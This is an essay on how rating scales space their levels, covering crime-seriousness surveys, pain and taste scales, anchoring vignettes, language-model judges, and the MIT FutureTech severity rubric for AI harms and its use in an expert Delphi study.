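Sellin and Wolfgang wanted to weight crime statistics by seriousness, which means adding scores across offences. Twenty separate fatal stabbings would total 714 points by the survey's figures, while a bomb that kills twenty people would count for 72.1. Raters might accept this difference, since the stabbings involve twenty separate decisions to kill, but they never rated twenty stabbings together.

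In a 1974 study, Ken Pease and colleagues asked 286 people how serious two offences of the same type were compared with one. Of these people, 32% thought two offences were twice as serious, 48% thought less than twice, and 20% thought more. In a second study, of 222 people, 75% said less than twice. The researchers concluded that seriousness is not additive.

The Bureau of Justice Statistics report, which Wolfgang co-wrote, replies that researchers should compare average scores instead of counting how many people gave each kind of answer. It prefers a 1975 study by Wellford and Wiatrowski, in which 118 Florida State University students rated both complex crimes and their component offences. The ratings of the complex crimes had a correlation of 0.97 with the summed ratings of their components.

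As with the Norwegian ratings, there are some large errors despite the correlation. One complex crime scored 16.3 times as high as the mildest when students rated it directly, but 37.3 times as high when the researchers added up its parts. Adding up the parts may therefore rank crimes reasonably well but more than double the seriousness score of a particular crime.

Gottfredson and colleagues found that extra money mattered less when a crime also involved violence. The upper limit of their scale could explain some of this, but the national survey, which had no upper limit, offers some support for the finding. In that survey, raising the loss from $10 to $1,000 added 5.2 points to the score for a simple theft outside a building, and between 0.3 and 3.1 points to the scores for robberies at gunpoint, depending on the injury. The pattern is not consistent, since the same increase added 9.9 points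 for a robbery by force in which the victim needed a doctor.

Other critics doubted that the weights were worth the effort. Alfred Blumstein compared the FBI's unweighted crime index with a weighted version for 1960 to 1972 and found a correlation of 0.9994. Property crimes are so common that they dominate both. But two totals that both rise over thirteen years will correlate strongly under many weightings. Stanley Turner also replied that most decisions in criminal justice concern individual cases, such as which defendant to prosecute first, and national totals are little help with those.

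More recent indices often take their weights from the courts. The Police Foundation (2017), a British think tank, saw opinion moving towards court sentencing as the most "democratically 'objective'" way to compare offences, and cited indices from Canada, Cambridge and the UK's Office for National Statistics. Days in prison are equal units that can be added, but equal differences in days may not be equal differences in seriousness, because a judge still has to decide how many days an offence deserves.

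## When raters read the same anchor differently: pain, taste and model judges

Nurses often ask patients to rate their pain from 0 to 10, where 10 means "worst pain imaginable". Patients all hear the same words, but each has to remember or imagine the worst pain. Anyone who averages these ratings, or those in the crime surveys, assumes that different people mean the same thing by the same number.

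Suppose a patient's score is $10S/E$, where $S$ is the intensity of the pain and $E$ is the intensity of the worst pain the patient can imagine. If two patients both report a 4, but $E$ is twice as large for the second patient, her pain is twice as intense. Both patients may be using even steps, but the second patient's steps are twice as large.

The psychologist Linda Bartoshuk thinks this happens in hospitals. In a lecture reported in the Association for Psychological Science's *Measuring Magnitude*, she argued that women who have given birth are probably in more pain when they report a 4 than men who report the same score. She inferred this from the pain each group is likely to have felt before, and such claims are hard to check. Her evidence comes mostly from taste, which is easier to check.

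### Words at measured distances

Many scales use words such as "weak" and "strong" instead of numbers, and their designers often space the words equally along a line. In 1982 the Swedish psychologist Gunnar Borg published a scale, now called CR10, that spaces them unevenly. "Weak" is at 2, "moderate" at 3, "strong" at 5 and "very strong" at 7, and people can rate a maximal sensation above 10.

Green, Shaffer and Gilmore (1993), in *Derivation and evaluation of a semantic scale of oral sensation magnitude*, measured the distances between such words for sensations in the mouth. They asked people to rate the intensity of the words alongside imagined sensations, such as the sweetness of a banana or the pain of biting one's tongue. They then placed each word on a line at its average intensity, which produced the labelled magnitude scale. The table gives each word's position out of 100, based on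 values in *A Replicable and Generalizable Neuroimaging‐Based Indicator of Pain Sensitivity Across Individuals*.

| Word | Position | Gap from the word above | Ratio to the word above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Barely detectable | 1.4 | | |
| Weak | 6.1 | 4.7 | 4.4 |
| Moderate | 17.2 | 11.1 | 2.8 |
| Strong | 35.4 | 18.2 | 2.1 |
| Very strong | 53.3 | 17.9 | 1.5 |
| Strongest imaginable | 100 | 46.7 | 1.9 |

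Raters see only the words, and the researcher reads off the numbers afterwards. Green and colleagues call the spacing roughly logarithmic, but it is very rough, since the ratios in the last column fall from 4.4 to 1.5. The gaps between "moderate" and "very strong" are nearly equal.

Green and colleagues found that spacing the words equally instead changed the ratings. For sweetness, cold and chemical irritation, the labelled scale gave results that were statistically indistinguishable from those of magnitude estimation. This is useful because marking a line is easier than judging ratios, as magnitude estimation requires, but it means that doubts about whether people can judge ratios at all also apply to the labelled scale.

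The two scales also differ in how they space the same words. "Strong" is 5.8 times as intense as "weak" on the labelled magnitude scale, but only 2.5 times as intense on CR10. The words may be spaced differently for physical exertion, which was Borg's main subject, than for taste. However, *Modern Psychophysics and the Assessment of Human Oral Sensation* (Snyder, Prescott and Bartoshuk, 2006) says that researchers have found the same spacing for many kinds of sensation. If so, the difference is harder to explain.

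### Taste-only and common endpoints

Some people can hardly taste PROP, a thyroid drug, while others find it extremely bitter. Bartoshuk calls those who find it most bitter supertasters. They have more of the small structures on the tongue that hold taste buds, and they feel more burn from chilli.

In one of her experiments, supertasters and other people rated the sweetness of a cola on a scale from zero to maximum sweetness. Both groups picked a point slightly above the middle. They then adjusted a tone until it was as loud as the cola was sweet. Supertasters set it to 90 decibels and the others to 80. An increase of 10 decibels roughly doubles the loudness, so the cola was about twice as sweet to the supertasters. The ratings didn't show this difference because the maximum sweetness supertasters had in mind was also about twice as sweet.

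Snyder and colleagues describe the words on such scales as elastic. Supertasters seem to space "weak", "medium" and "strong" in the same proportions as other people, but over a wider range. The ratio between two groups' scores is then the true ratio of their sensations divided by the ratio of their endpoints. If the endpoint is 1.5 times as intense for supertasters, a drink that tastes twice as intense to them gets a score only 1.33 times as high as other people's. A drink that tastes 1.5 times as intense to supertasters gets the same score from both groups, and one that tastes 1.2 times as intense to them gets a lower score from them than from other people.

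Such reversals have appeared in real data. *Comparing Sensory Experiences Across Individuals* (Bartoshuk, 2000) discusses a 1991 study in which everyone had to place the bitterness of one quinine solution at the top of the scale. People who could not taste PROP then appeared to find another substance, potassium chloride, more bitter than tasters did. Bartoshuk's explanation is that both substances are more bitter to tasters, but the difference is larger for quinine. An anchor can therefore stand for different amounts to different raters even when it is a concrete, physically identical example.

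Matching to sound avoids this if hearing is unrelated to the ability to taste PROP. Individuals may hear the tone differently, as long as it is equally loud to the two groups on average. Bartoshuk first used table salt as the standard, but it turned out to taste stronger to supertasters. An early check with tones missed this, probably because the researchers presented the tones among PROP samples. A tone seems louder after a very bitter taste, so salt seemed weaker to supertasters by comparison.

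Bartoshuk then applied the same idea to the labelled magnitude scale, changing its top from the strongest imaginable sensation in the mouth to the strongest imaginable sensation of any kind. In *Valid across-group comparisons with labeled scales*, one hundred people rated tastes and tones both on this version and by matching. Snyder and colleagues report that the two methods give similar group differences in the bitterness of PROP. The methods rest on different assumptions, so their agreement is decent evidence for both. As a check that does not rely on ratings alone, both methods also produce strong correlations between taste intensity and the density of taste structures on the tongue, while category scales produce much weaker ones.

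Part of that failure comes from the limited room at the top of category scales. When 97 people rated paper soaked in PROP, over half placed it above "very strong" on the labelled scale, but the nine-point scale stopped at "very strong". In another comparison, the correlation between the bitterness of PROP and the sweetness of sugar was 0.32 on the labelled scale and 0.09 on a nine-point scale.

The common endpoint still depends on the rater, because people differ in how intensely they imagine things. Snyder and colleagues therefore suggested "strongest sensation of any kind ever experienced" instead, but this brings back the problem of the patient who has been through something worse. Individual ratings are also hard to interpret. *One of the major challenges of masking the bitter taste in medications* mentions a quinine solution that people rated anywhere from 8.7 to 90 on the common-endpoint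 scale. Some probably tasted it more strongly and some probably used the scale differently, but we can't tell the two apart from the ratings alone.

The Association for Psychological Science's *On Self Reports* replies to Bartoshuk that all methods have flaws, so giving up adjective scales in particular is arbitrary. How much the flaw matters depends on the comparison. If researchers assign people to groups at random, the groups' endpoints should be equal on average. If the same panel rates two AI systems, each rater's endpoint applies to both. The problem is worst when different kinds of people rate different things, such as when security engineers rate cyberattacks and doctors rate medical errors.

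### Anchoring vignettes

Matching to sound takes laboratory equipment. In 2004 the political scientist Gary King and colleagues proposed a survey method called anchoring vignettes. Respondents rate themselves and several short written cases, which are the same for everyone. The researcher then looks at where each person's self-rating falls among their ratings of the cases.

Suppose two people rate how much say they have in local government, from 1 for none to 5 for a great deal, and both answer 3. They also rate three fictional residents. Officials ignore Ana, Ben sometimes gets a reply, and Carla often gets policies changed. The first person rates the residents 1, 2 and 4, and the second rates them 2, 4 and 5.

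Three cases give seven possible positions: below Ana, level with Ana, between Ana and Ben, and so on up to above Carla. The first respondent's 3 falls between Ben and Carla, which is position 5, and the second respondent's 3 falls between Ana and Ben, which is position 3. The first respondent therefore reports having more say, although both answered 3. In King's data, Chinese respondents had reported more say in government than Mexican respondents, and the correction reversed the order.

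The seven positions form only an ordinal scale, so a researcher who wants to average them still has to establish how far apart the cases are.

The method also assumes that people use the scale in the same way for themselves as for the cases, and that everyone understands each case as describing the same level. *Slipping Anchor?* (Teresa Bago d'Uva and colleagues, 2011) tested both assumptions with older people in England who had rated their physical and mental functioning. It tested the first using objective measures of functioning. For the second, it checked whether the perceived gap between two cases varied systematically from one kind of person to another, which it should not if everyone understood the cases alike. The paper rejected both assumptions, although a weaker test did not reject the first for mental functioning.

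A panel rating AI incidents would be in a somewhat better position, because its members would not be rating themselves and would judge the fixed cases and the new ones from the same standpoint. Members could still understand the same fixed case differently. If a case says that an attack disabled a hospital's records for a day, a doctor may picture missed treatments while an engineer pictures a restored backup.

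### Choosing response words with equal gaps

Survey designers can also keep ordinary numbered answers and choose evenly spaced words to label them. Casper, Edwards and colleagues (2020) estimated the distances between common response words for agreement, frequency, amount and other kinds of question in *Selecting Response Anchors With Equal Intervals for Summated Rating Scales*. They also ran several studies and found that correlations were consistently weaker when the gaps were unequal.

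An earlier dissertation by the lead author shows how one can estimate such distances. Casper (2013), in *Constructing Equal Distance Response Anchors*, had 301 business students put lists of words in order and converted the ranks into positions using the normal curve. The recommended five-point agreement scale runs as follows:

| Response | Position | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Strongly disagree | 1.9 | |
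| Disagree | 3.4 | 1.5 |
| Neither agree nor disagree | 4.7 | 1.3 |
| Moderately agree | 6.1 | 1.4 |
| Very much agree | 7.5 | 1.4 |

The words on the two sides don't mirror each other, so a designer who relied on symmetry would have chosen different words. Casper also found that "sometimes" and "occasionally" fall at almost the same point, although surveys often use them as separate levels.

However, the gaps of 1.3 to 1.5 depend partly on which phrases were in the list, because the positions were derived from ranks. Adding five phrases between "moderately agree" and "very much agree" would move those two further apart without changing what they mean. Asking people directly which of two gaps is larger would avoid this problem.

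### Rating against placed examples

*Goldilocks* (Chen, Weld and Zhang, 2021) describes a rating tool that replaces most of the words with reference examples. Raters see a line with five to seven examples spread along it. They move a marker up from the bottom until they reach an example they can't confidently place below the new item, then move a second marker down from the top in the same way. The two markers give a range, and a wide range means the rater finds the item hard to distinguish from its neighbours.

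The range separates two kinds of uncertainty that a single number mixes. Raters may all give the same wide range because the item is ambiguous, or narrow ranges in different places because they disagree. The tool also adds each rater's earlier items to the line, so they can compare new items with their past decisions.

To test the examples on their own, Chen and colleagues had crowd workers place each item at a single point, using either a seven-point scale with word labels or a line with seven examples. Ten workers rated each item in each condition. They measured disagreement by the standard error of an item's average rating, on a scale from 0 to 1. The standard error fell from 0.073 with word labels to 0.064 with examples for the toxicity of online comments, and from 0.064 to 0.055 for how filling a pictured meal looked.

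Both reductions are about 13%. If raters are independent, the standard error shrinks with the square root of their number, so the examples helped about as much as using 13 raters instead of 10. That gain is modest, but it takes little extra work once the examples exist. In a third task, raters estimated the age of people in photographs. The scale was in years, so it needed no word labels, and disagreement was only 0.028 even without examples. Chen and colleagues conclude that examples help where raters lack a shared understanding of the scale.

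Raters can agree on a position that is wrong. Earlier average ratings determined where the toxicity and food examples sat on the new scale, so any unevenness in those ratings carried over.

### Language models as raters

Researchers now often ask a language model to do the rating (LLM-as-a-judge). Vaugrante and Hagendorff (2026), in *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter*, cite an analysis of text-generation research in which fewer than 8% of studies using a model judge explicitly validated it against human judgement. They ran such a check on ten recent models, which rated the sentiment of 501 sentences and the toxicity of 521. Between 10 and 15 people had rated each sentence from 1 to 7.

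The models' scores typically differed from the human ones by 0.37 points on a single sentence for sentiment, and by more than 0.5 for most toxicity judges. The average difference across sentences was only 0.11 points because errors in opposite directions cancel. Even a model that matched the human scores perfectly would reproduce any uneven steps in them.

The choice of numbers also affected the scores. Vaugrante and Hagendorff asked for scores from 1 to 7, from −3 to 3, from 0 to 1 and from 0 to 100, then converted them all to the 1–7 scale. Changing only the scale could shift a judge's average score by up to 0.93 points. The 1 to 7 and −3 to 3 scales both have seven whole-number levels, so a judge that treated the numbers only as positions would give equivalent scores on both. But models using the −3 to 3 scale rated toxicity 0.31 points too high on average, probably because they took 0,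 the middle of that scale, to mean "neutral", which for toxicity belongs near the bottom.

Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge*, compared scales of 0–5, 0–10 and 0–100. Six older models and twelve people rated 150 items on all three. The researchers measured absolute agreement, which falls if one rater's scores are consistently higher than another's, even if both rank the items in the same order. Models and people agreed best on the 0–5 scale and worst on 0–10. Raters could use fractions on every scale, so the difference came from the range and not from how finely they could score.

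Vaugrante and Hagendorff, by contrast, found that finer scales did slightly better, with an average error per sentence of 0.44 points on the 0–1 and 0–100 scales and 0.55 on the others. They did not test 0–5 or 0–10, and the tasks were different, so the studies don't directly contradict each other. Together they give little reason to expect one range to be best for every task. Li and colleagues also found that a model scored the same items less consistently across ranges when it judged the quality of open-ended writing. Converting scores between ranges by simple arithmetic is therefore risky, especially for the subjective judgements where evaluators most want a scale.

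Several studies have found that model judges also avoid extreme ratings and compress their scores towards the middle, as *Auditing Multimodal LLM Raters* (2026) notes. If a judge shrank every distance by the same proportion, a researcher could correct the scores by stretching them. If it compressed only the ends, the step from 8 to 9 would cover a larger difference in quality than the step from 5 to 6, and an average would understate the worst cases. Some judges favour a particular score instead, and *Evaluating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) reports a preference for 4.

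In that study, reordering or relabeling the rubric's levels shifted the scores somewhat but left their overall distribution largely intact, except for the small model Qwen3-8B. Attaching a score to a reference answer had a substantial effect. Reference examples can therefore shift a model's scale as well as steady it, much as the quinine solution did for human tasters.

Examples can also help. In Vaugrante and Hagendorff's toxicity task, the average bias was 0.21 points with a short instruction and 0.12 with a long prompt that included examples. Sentiment ratings, where the models already agreed closely with people, barely changed. The long prompt also described the levels and gave reasoning steps, so the examples may account for only part of the improvement. Some of it came from correcting the misreading of the −3 to 3 scale.

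Having fewer levels does not remove the problem. When the same ten models marked 600 answers as correct or incorrect, they were right 96.5% of the time on average. But switching models changed the share of errors that came from accepting wrong answers by up to 56.1 percentage points, and detailed prompts lowered that share by 28.9 points. The average judge made only about 21 errors, so these shifts hardly affected accuracy, but they could matter when comparing systems with nearly equal scores.

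Asking a model which of two cases is worse avoids numbers, but the answers may be inconsistent. Li and colleagues cite a 2025 study in which leading model judges gave inconsistent preferences in roughly a quarter of difficult cases. Some judges prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, and no set of scores can reproduce such a cycle. Even a perfectly consistent judge would supply only an order, because Thurstone's method needs disagreement to produce distances. An evaluator could get some disagreement by using several models, but the distances would then depend on which models were chosen.

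## Five levels of AI harm: the MIT severity rubric

Defining "severe" with figures is one way to stop raters from interpreting it differently. MIT FutureTech, a research group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, publishes a rubric that does this for AI harms. For example, a financial loss is severe if it is between $100 million and $10 billion. Experts have used the rubric to rate future risks, and a language model uses a version of it to rate past incidents.

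### From a list of harms to five levels

The rubric's categories come from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a think tank at Georgetown University. CSET's *Adding structure to AI harm* (2023) separates tangible harm, which people can observe and verify, from intangible harm, which they cannot observe directly or which has no physical effect. It also separates harm that has occurred from harm that may occur. It does not grade harms by severity, which CSET left to future versions of the framework.

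The researcher Simon Mylius added the levels. *Scalable AI Incident Classification* (Mylius, 2025) describes a tool that uses a language model to read reports from the AI Incident Database, a public collection of cases, and rate the severity of each harm. The results appear on the MIT AI Risk Repository's *AI Incident Tracker*, which now has 13 categories of harm with five levels each. According to the Repository, its quantifiable criteria support objective assessment, and the model agrees with expert consensus about as well as two experts agree with each other. The article on this agreement has not yet been published.

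*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) used a version of the rubric with ten categories to compare 24 kinds of AI risk. It was a Delphi study, in which experts answer anonymously over several rounds and can revise their answers after seeing everyone else's. It ran from September to November 2025 with 272 experts, of whom 214 completed all three rounds.

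### How wide the levels are

The table gives the bands for deaths and financial loss. If a band spans two factors of ten, its upper limit is a hundred times its lower limit.

| Level | Deaths | Factors of ten | Financial loss | Factors of ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 Negligible | None; minor injuries at most | | Under $10,000 | |
| 2 Minor | None; moderate to severe injuries | | $10,000 to $1 million | 2 |
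| 3 Substantial | 1 to 99 | 2 | $1 million to $100 million | 2 |
| 4 Severe | Up to 1 million | 4 | $100 million to $10 billion | 2 |
| 5 Catastrophic | More than 1 million | Almost 4 | $100 billion to over $10 trillion | 2 or more |

The severe band for deaths has no stated lower limit, but the band below it ends at 99, so the severe band presumably starts at 100 deaths. The catastrophic band ends at the world's population of about 8 billion.

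The money bands are evenly spaced on a logarithmic scale up to $10 billion. The catastrophic band doesn't start until $100 billion, so a loss of $50 billion has no level. The death bands are less evenly spaced. Their threshold rises a hundredfold from substantial to severe and ten-thousandfold from severe to catastrophic.

Some other columns have similar problems. The rubric defines a rights violation as affecting "thousands" of people at both the minor and substantial levels, and "hundreds of thousands to millions" at the severe level, so a violation that affects 40,000 people is hard to place. Harmful content also affects thousands at the same two levels, so the rater has to tell them apart by the kind of content, such as hate speech or incitement to violence.

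Even exact figures leave room to disagree about what to count. The tracker rates single incidents, so it leaves out harms that build up over many events, such as lost jobs. The Delphi experts estimated the harm a whole class of risks might do in five years. One expected discrimination by AI systems to cause at least 100 deaths over that period even with mitigations, and doubted that anyone could keep the financial damage under $20 billion a year. On the rubric, the deaths count as severe. The financial damage falls into the gap if only one year is counted, but five years of it comes to $100 billion, which is catastrophic.

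Another expert asked what the harm should be compared with. Doctors estimate kidney function with a formula that overestimates it for some groups of patients, who then miss out on transplants. The expert put the deaths at perhaps dozens to hundreds a year, but the alternative might be an expensive blood test that the same patients could not get. Raters who subtract the deaths that would occur under that alternative could choose a lower severity level than raters who don't.

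### The price of a death

MIT FutureTech told the experts to rate a risk that could cause several types of harm by the highest level that any of those harms reached. A loss of $100 billion with no deaths therefore gets the same rating as a million deaths with no financial loss. Dividing the dollar threshold by the death threshold gives an implied price of $100,000 per death.

The implied price per death is ten times higher at the lower edges of the two levels below the catastrophic one, where $1 million corresponds to one death and $100 million to 100 deaths. At the top of the severe band it is only $10,000, because $10 billion corresponds to a million deaths. Saeri and colleagues originally started the catastrophic band at $10 billion too, but raised the figure after pilot testers pointed out that some risks already cause more damage than that every year. This change created the gap between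 the two bands and raised the implied price at the catastrophic threshold from $10,000 to $100,000.

Legal thresholds imply a much higher dollar value per person. California's SB 53, a 2025 law on the most advanced AI models, defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. Dividing $1 billion by 50 gives $20 million per person killed or seriously injured. The MIT rubric would rate 51 deaths as substantial and a loss of just over $1 billion as severe, so the law's two thresholds fall at different levels. It would rate an incident that seriously injured 51 people and killed nobody as minor.

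New York's RAISE Act, as the state legislature passed it in June 2025, paired the same $1 billion with 100 deaths or serious injuries, which works out to $10 million per person. Later amendments brought its text close to California's.

Forecasters have used an even higher dollar value per death. Saeri and colleagues say their results are within an order of magnitude of estimates from forecasting platforms, and cite a Metaculus question about whether AI will cause 1,000 deaths or $200 billion in losses. The question's threshold for deaths is a thousandth of the one for the rubric's catastrophic level, while its threshold for losses is twice as high. Similar probabilities for the two events are therefore weak evidence that either estimate is right.

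| Threshold | People | Money | Money per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIT rubric, substantial | 1 death | $1 million | $1 million |
| MIT rubric, severe | 100 deaths | $100 million | $1 million |
| MIT rubric, catastrophic | 1 million deaths | $100 billion | $100,000 |
| California's SB 53 | 50 deaths or serious injuries | $1 billion | $20 million |
| Metaculus question | 1,000 deaths | $200 billion | $200 million |

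Some rows of the table may not reflect a considered view of what a life is worth, because legislators can decide that two kinds of disaster are each bad enough to regulate without thinking them equally bad. But anyone who averages levels across different kinds of harm needs each level to stand for the same amount of harm, whether people die or fall into debt.

Intangible harms are even harder to match. At the severe level, "apartheid-like conditions" and the extinction of species share a row with a loss of $100 million. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that the anchors at one level might not be equivalent, and suggest that authoritarian lock-in could be closer to 100 million deaths than to the 1 million beside it. They think agreeing on the anchors would take a separate Delphi study. They also warn that experts may have concentrated on whichever harm was easiest to quantify, such as financial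 loss. Two experts who both give a risk a 20% chance of catastrophe could therefore have very different harms in mind.

None of the rubric's ten categories covers harm to AI systems themselves, so experts who rated risks to AI welfare had to adapt the human rights category. Many found this difficult, and the study warns against reading their low ratings as a judgement that the risk is unimportant.

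### Averaging the levels

For each risk, the experts distributed 100 percentage points across the five levels. MIT FutureTech's *Severity × Likelihood* then scores the levels from 1 to 5 and averages the scores, weighted by those percentages. In its example, a risk with chances of 20%, 30%, 30%, 15% and 5% for levels 1 to 5 has an expected severity of 2.55.

In the Delphi study, "dangerous capabilities" and "competitive dynamics" both average 3.49 if organisations carry on as they do now. The first covers AI systems with abilities such as deceiving people or helping design weapons, and the second covers developers or states that race each other and release unsafe systems. The experts gave dangerous capabilities a 21.5% chance of causing catastrophe within five years, and competitive dynamics a 16.6% chance.

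The tie depends on catastrophe counting as exactly 5, and a different value would break it without any change in the experts' beliefs. Each extra point for the top level adds 0.215 to the average for dangerous capabilities and 0.166 to the average for competitive dynamics. If catastrophe counts as 10, the averages are 4.57 and 4.32. If it counts as 4.1, barely more than a severe harm, they are 3.30 and 3.34, and competitive dynamics becomes the worse risk.

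If each level instead counts ten times as much as the one below, the values become 1, 10, 100, 1,000 and 10,000. Calculating the new averages exactly would require the chance of every level, but the old average and the chance of catastrophe together limit what the other chances can be. The new average is lowest if the remaining probability is all on levels 3 and 4, and highest if it is all on levels 1 and 4. The last column below gives the lowest and highest possible new averages for the five risks with the highest average severity.

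| Risk | Average, levels as 1 to 5 | Chance of catastrophe | Average, levels as 1 to 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% | 2,280 to 2,690 |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% | 2,240 to 2,650 |
| Competitive dynamics | 3.49 | 16.6% | 1,890 to 2,270 |
| Power centralisation | 3.47 | 18.0% | 1,980 to 2,380 |
| False information | 3.44 | 12.8% | 1,530 to 1,920 |

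The ranges for dangerous capabilities and competitive dynamics do not overlap, although a very unlikely combination of rounding errors in the published figures could just close the gap. If the rest of the probability is distributed similarly for both risks, dangerous capabilities are about 20% worse than competitive dynamics. Dangerous capabilities were only 0.05 points above false information on the original scale, and are now 40 to 50% above it. Power centralisation probably overtakes competitive dynamics.

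Even a factor of ten per level is small by the rubric's own standards. If each level is weighted by the financial loss at which its band starts, the catastrophic level contributes over 99% of the average. Dangerous capabilities are then about 30% worse than competitive dynamics, because their chance of catastrophe is about 30% higher.

These results don't prove that dangerous capabilities are the greater risk. The 95% confidence interval for the chance of catastrophe is 16.9% to 26.4% for dangerous capabilities and 12.0% to 21.6% for competitive dynamics, so the two overlap considerably. Experts also rated only the risks they said they knew about. Of the 272 experts, 120 claimed expertise in dangerous capabilities and 68 in competitive dynamics, so the two estimates may come from different groups with different ideas of what counts as a catastrophe.

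Spacing also affects claims about how much mitigations help. The experts repeated their estimates for a scenario with pragmatic, cost-effective mitigations, and the average severity of each of the 24 risks fell by 0.36 to 0.53 points. The MIT AI Risk Repository's *Severity Rankings* sorts the risks by this fall. A fall of 0.4 could mean a 40% chance of moving from minor to negligible or a 40% chance of moving from catastrophic to severe, and the sorting treats these as equal.

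### The 10% line

The study's main finding is that, without further mitigations, 18 of the 24 risks have at least a 10% chance of catastrophe. Renumbering the levels would not change this result, because it uses no averages and depends only on where the catastrophic level begins.

Moving that boundary could change the results, though. Saeri and colleagues say that small changes in the anchors could move individual risks across the 10% line, which they chose as a reference level, not an objective threshold. False information is above the line at 12.8%, but its confidence interval extends down to 8.9%. With mitigations, five risks remain above the line, all at 11% or 12%. The experts who imagined a financial catastrophe would presumably have given higher figures if the band had still started at $10 billion.

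The MIT AI Risk Repository's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* goes further and says that a 10% chance of catastrophe over five years would be "intolerable" under most established frameworks for governing risk. It cites dam safety guidelines, which are mainly about protecting lives, whereas an AI risk can reach the catastrophic level through financial loss alone. How well the comparison works therefore depends on whether losing $100 billion is as bad as a million deaths.

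Surveys can also produce very different estimates because they define catastrophe differently. An earlier forecasting tournament set the threshold at 800 million deaths, and its estimates for 2030 ranged from 0.01% to 0.35%. Saeri and colleagues attribute these lower figures partly to the stricter definition. They also acknowledge that specialists in a risk often give extreme outcomes higher probabilities than forecasters with good track records do.

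### Rankings that survive any numbering

Comparing two risks at every percentile, to see whether one has the higher average under any increasing numbering, is easy with five levels. Write $S_k$ for the chance that a harm reaches level $k$ or above, and $v_k$ for the value of level $k$. The average is then

$$v_1+(v_2-v_1)S_2+(v_3-v_2)S_3+(v_4-v_3)S_4+(v_5-v_4)S_5.$$

Each gap between levels counts in proportion to the chance of crossing it. One risk is therefore at least as bad as another, whatever the sizes of the gaps, if it is at least as likely to reach each level. If it is less likely to reach even one level, a large enough gap below that level makes the other risk worse. Statisticians call this condition first-order stochastic dominance.

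The published figures are enough to show that dangerous capabilities and competitive dynamics fail the test. With the levels counted as 1 to 5, every gap is 1, so the average is 1 plus the sum of the chances of reaching levels 2, 3, 4 and 5. The two risks have the same average, so their sums must be equal. Dangerous capabilities are 4.9 percentage points more likely to reach catastrophe, so their other three chances must add up to 4.9 points less. Competitive dynamics must therefore be more likely to reach at least one of levels 2, 3 and 4. By the same reasoning, at least seven of the ten pairs among the five risks in the table fail, even allowing for rounding.

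Economists have had this argument about happiness surveys, in which people typically say whether they are very happy, pretty happy or not too happy. Bond and Lang (2019), in *The Sad Truth about Happiness Scales*, examined nine prominent areas of happiness research and could reverse the standard result in each by stretching the scale in a way they considered plausible.

Their objection also applies within levels. Suppose risk A always kills 100 people, while risk B is equally likely to kill one person or 900,000. A always reaches the severe level and B reaches it only half the time, so A passes the test against B. Yet B kills about 450,000 people on average. Passing the test guarantees a higher average level, but it guarantees more deaths on average only if the deaths within each level are about the same for both risks. That is a strong assumption when the severe level covers anything from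 100 deaths to a million.

### Measures that use only the order

If the sizes of the gaps between levels are unknown, one option is to use only the order of the levels. Vei, Giudici and colleagues (2025) argue for this in *AI Harmonics*, saying that numerical severity scores are often arbitrary or inconsistent. According to them, curators of the AI Incident Database often rate the same incident's severity differently because they have incomplete information. They propose an index of how concentrated each type of harm is across ordered levels of severity. They applied it to incidents from AIAAIC, another public database, and found political and physical harms the most concentrated.

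Vei and colleagues compare their index with the Criticality Index, which comes from work on cyber risk and averages the ranks of incidents. Averaging ranks may not solve the spacing problem. On a five-level scale, the shares of incidents at or below each level add up to 6 minus the average level. So if the ranks are just the level numbers, an index built from the sum of these shares contains the same information as the ordinary average from 1 to 5, and it also treats the gaps between levels as equal. Vei and colleagues note that the two indices are linear transformations of each other when applied to the same ranks, so their index would have this problem too.

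Their index is a variation on the Gini coefficient, which economists use to measure income inequality. They say the ordinary Gini coefficient can be used where numerical severities exist, and give the ratings in the AI Incident Tracker as an example. But those ratings are numbered levels, and the Gini coefficient needs a true zero, because adding the same amount to everyone's income makes incomes proportionally more equal. Renumbering the tracker's levels as 0 to 4 would therefore change the coefficient even though the incidents were the same.

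Medians and the chance of reaching a given level depend only on the order of the levels. The Delphi study also asked every expert to pick up to three risks that concerned them most, which gives a ranking that doesn't need a severity scale. Weapons and cyberattacks came first at 26.8%, followed by power centralisation at 23.5%. Overreliance on AI came eighth, though it was twentieth by average severity. The experts may have worried about something the rubric misses, or unfamiliar risks may have seemed less pressing to them.

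Using only the order of the levels leaves many questions unanswered. If neither of two risks passes the test against the other, a regulator with enough money to address only one still has to decide how much worse a catastrophe is than a severe harm.

### Bands that multiply

Another option is to repair the spacing by adding just one level, so that deaths and money rise together. The bands for deaths could start at 1, 100, 10,000 and 1 million, and those for money at $1 million, $100 million, $10 billion and $1 trillion. Each level would then start at a hundred times the one below, no loss would fall into a gap, and the implied price would be $1 million per death throughout. Anyone who thought that price wrong could correct it by multiplying every money threshold by the same factor.

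Saeri and colleagues considered adding a level to close the gap at $50 billion, but decided it would demand more of the experts without a proportionate gain in precision. That choice is reasonable for estimating only the chance of catastrophe, but less so for averaging the levels.

The UK's National Risk Register, the government's public assessment of possible emergencies, has narrower bands for deaths. They start at 1, 9, 41 and 201, and the top band covers everything over 1,000. After the second, each band starts at about five times the one before. These bands separate a train crash from a large terrorist attack much better than the MIT rubric does, but an AI disaster that killed 2,000 people would get the same rating as one that killed 2 million. With only five levels, the designer has to choose between narrow bands and a wide range.

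Even if each level stands for the same multiple of the deaths in the level below, a user of the scale must still choose whether to average the level numbers, from 1 to 5, or the deaths. Averaging level numbers may be closer to people's judgements, but it gives catastrophe little weight and so hides much of the disagreement among the Delphi experts, who disagreed most about the top level. An average of deaths depends almost entirely on that level, so it magnifies their disagreement.

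### Severity against likelihood

Many organisations avoid a single average by plotting severity against likelihood. A risk matrix divides each axis into a few bands and colours each cell by priority. MIT FutureTech has a similar chart without cells, which plots a risk's expected severity against its chance of causing at least substantial harm. It says that risks in the upper right need immediate attention.

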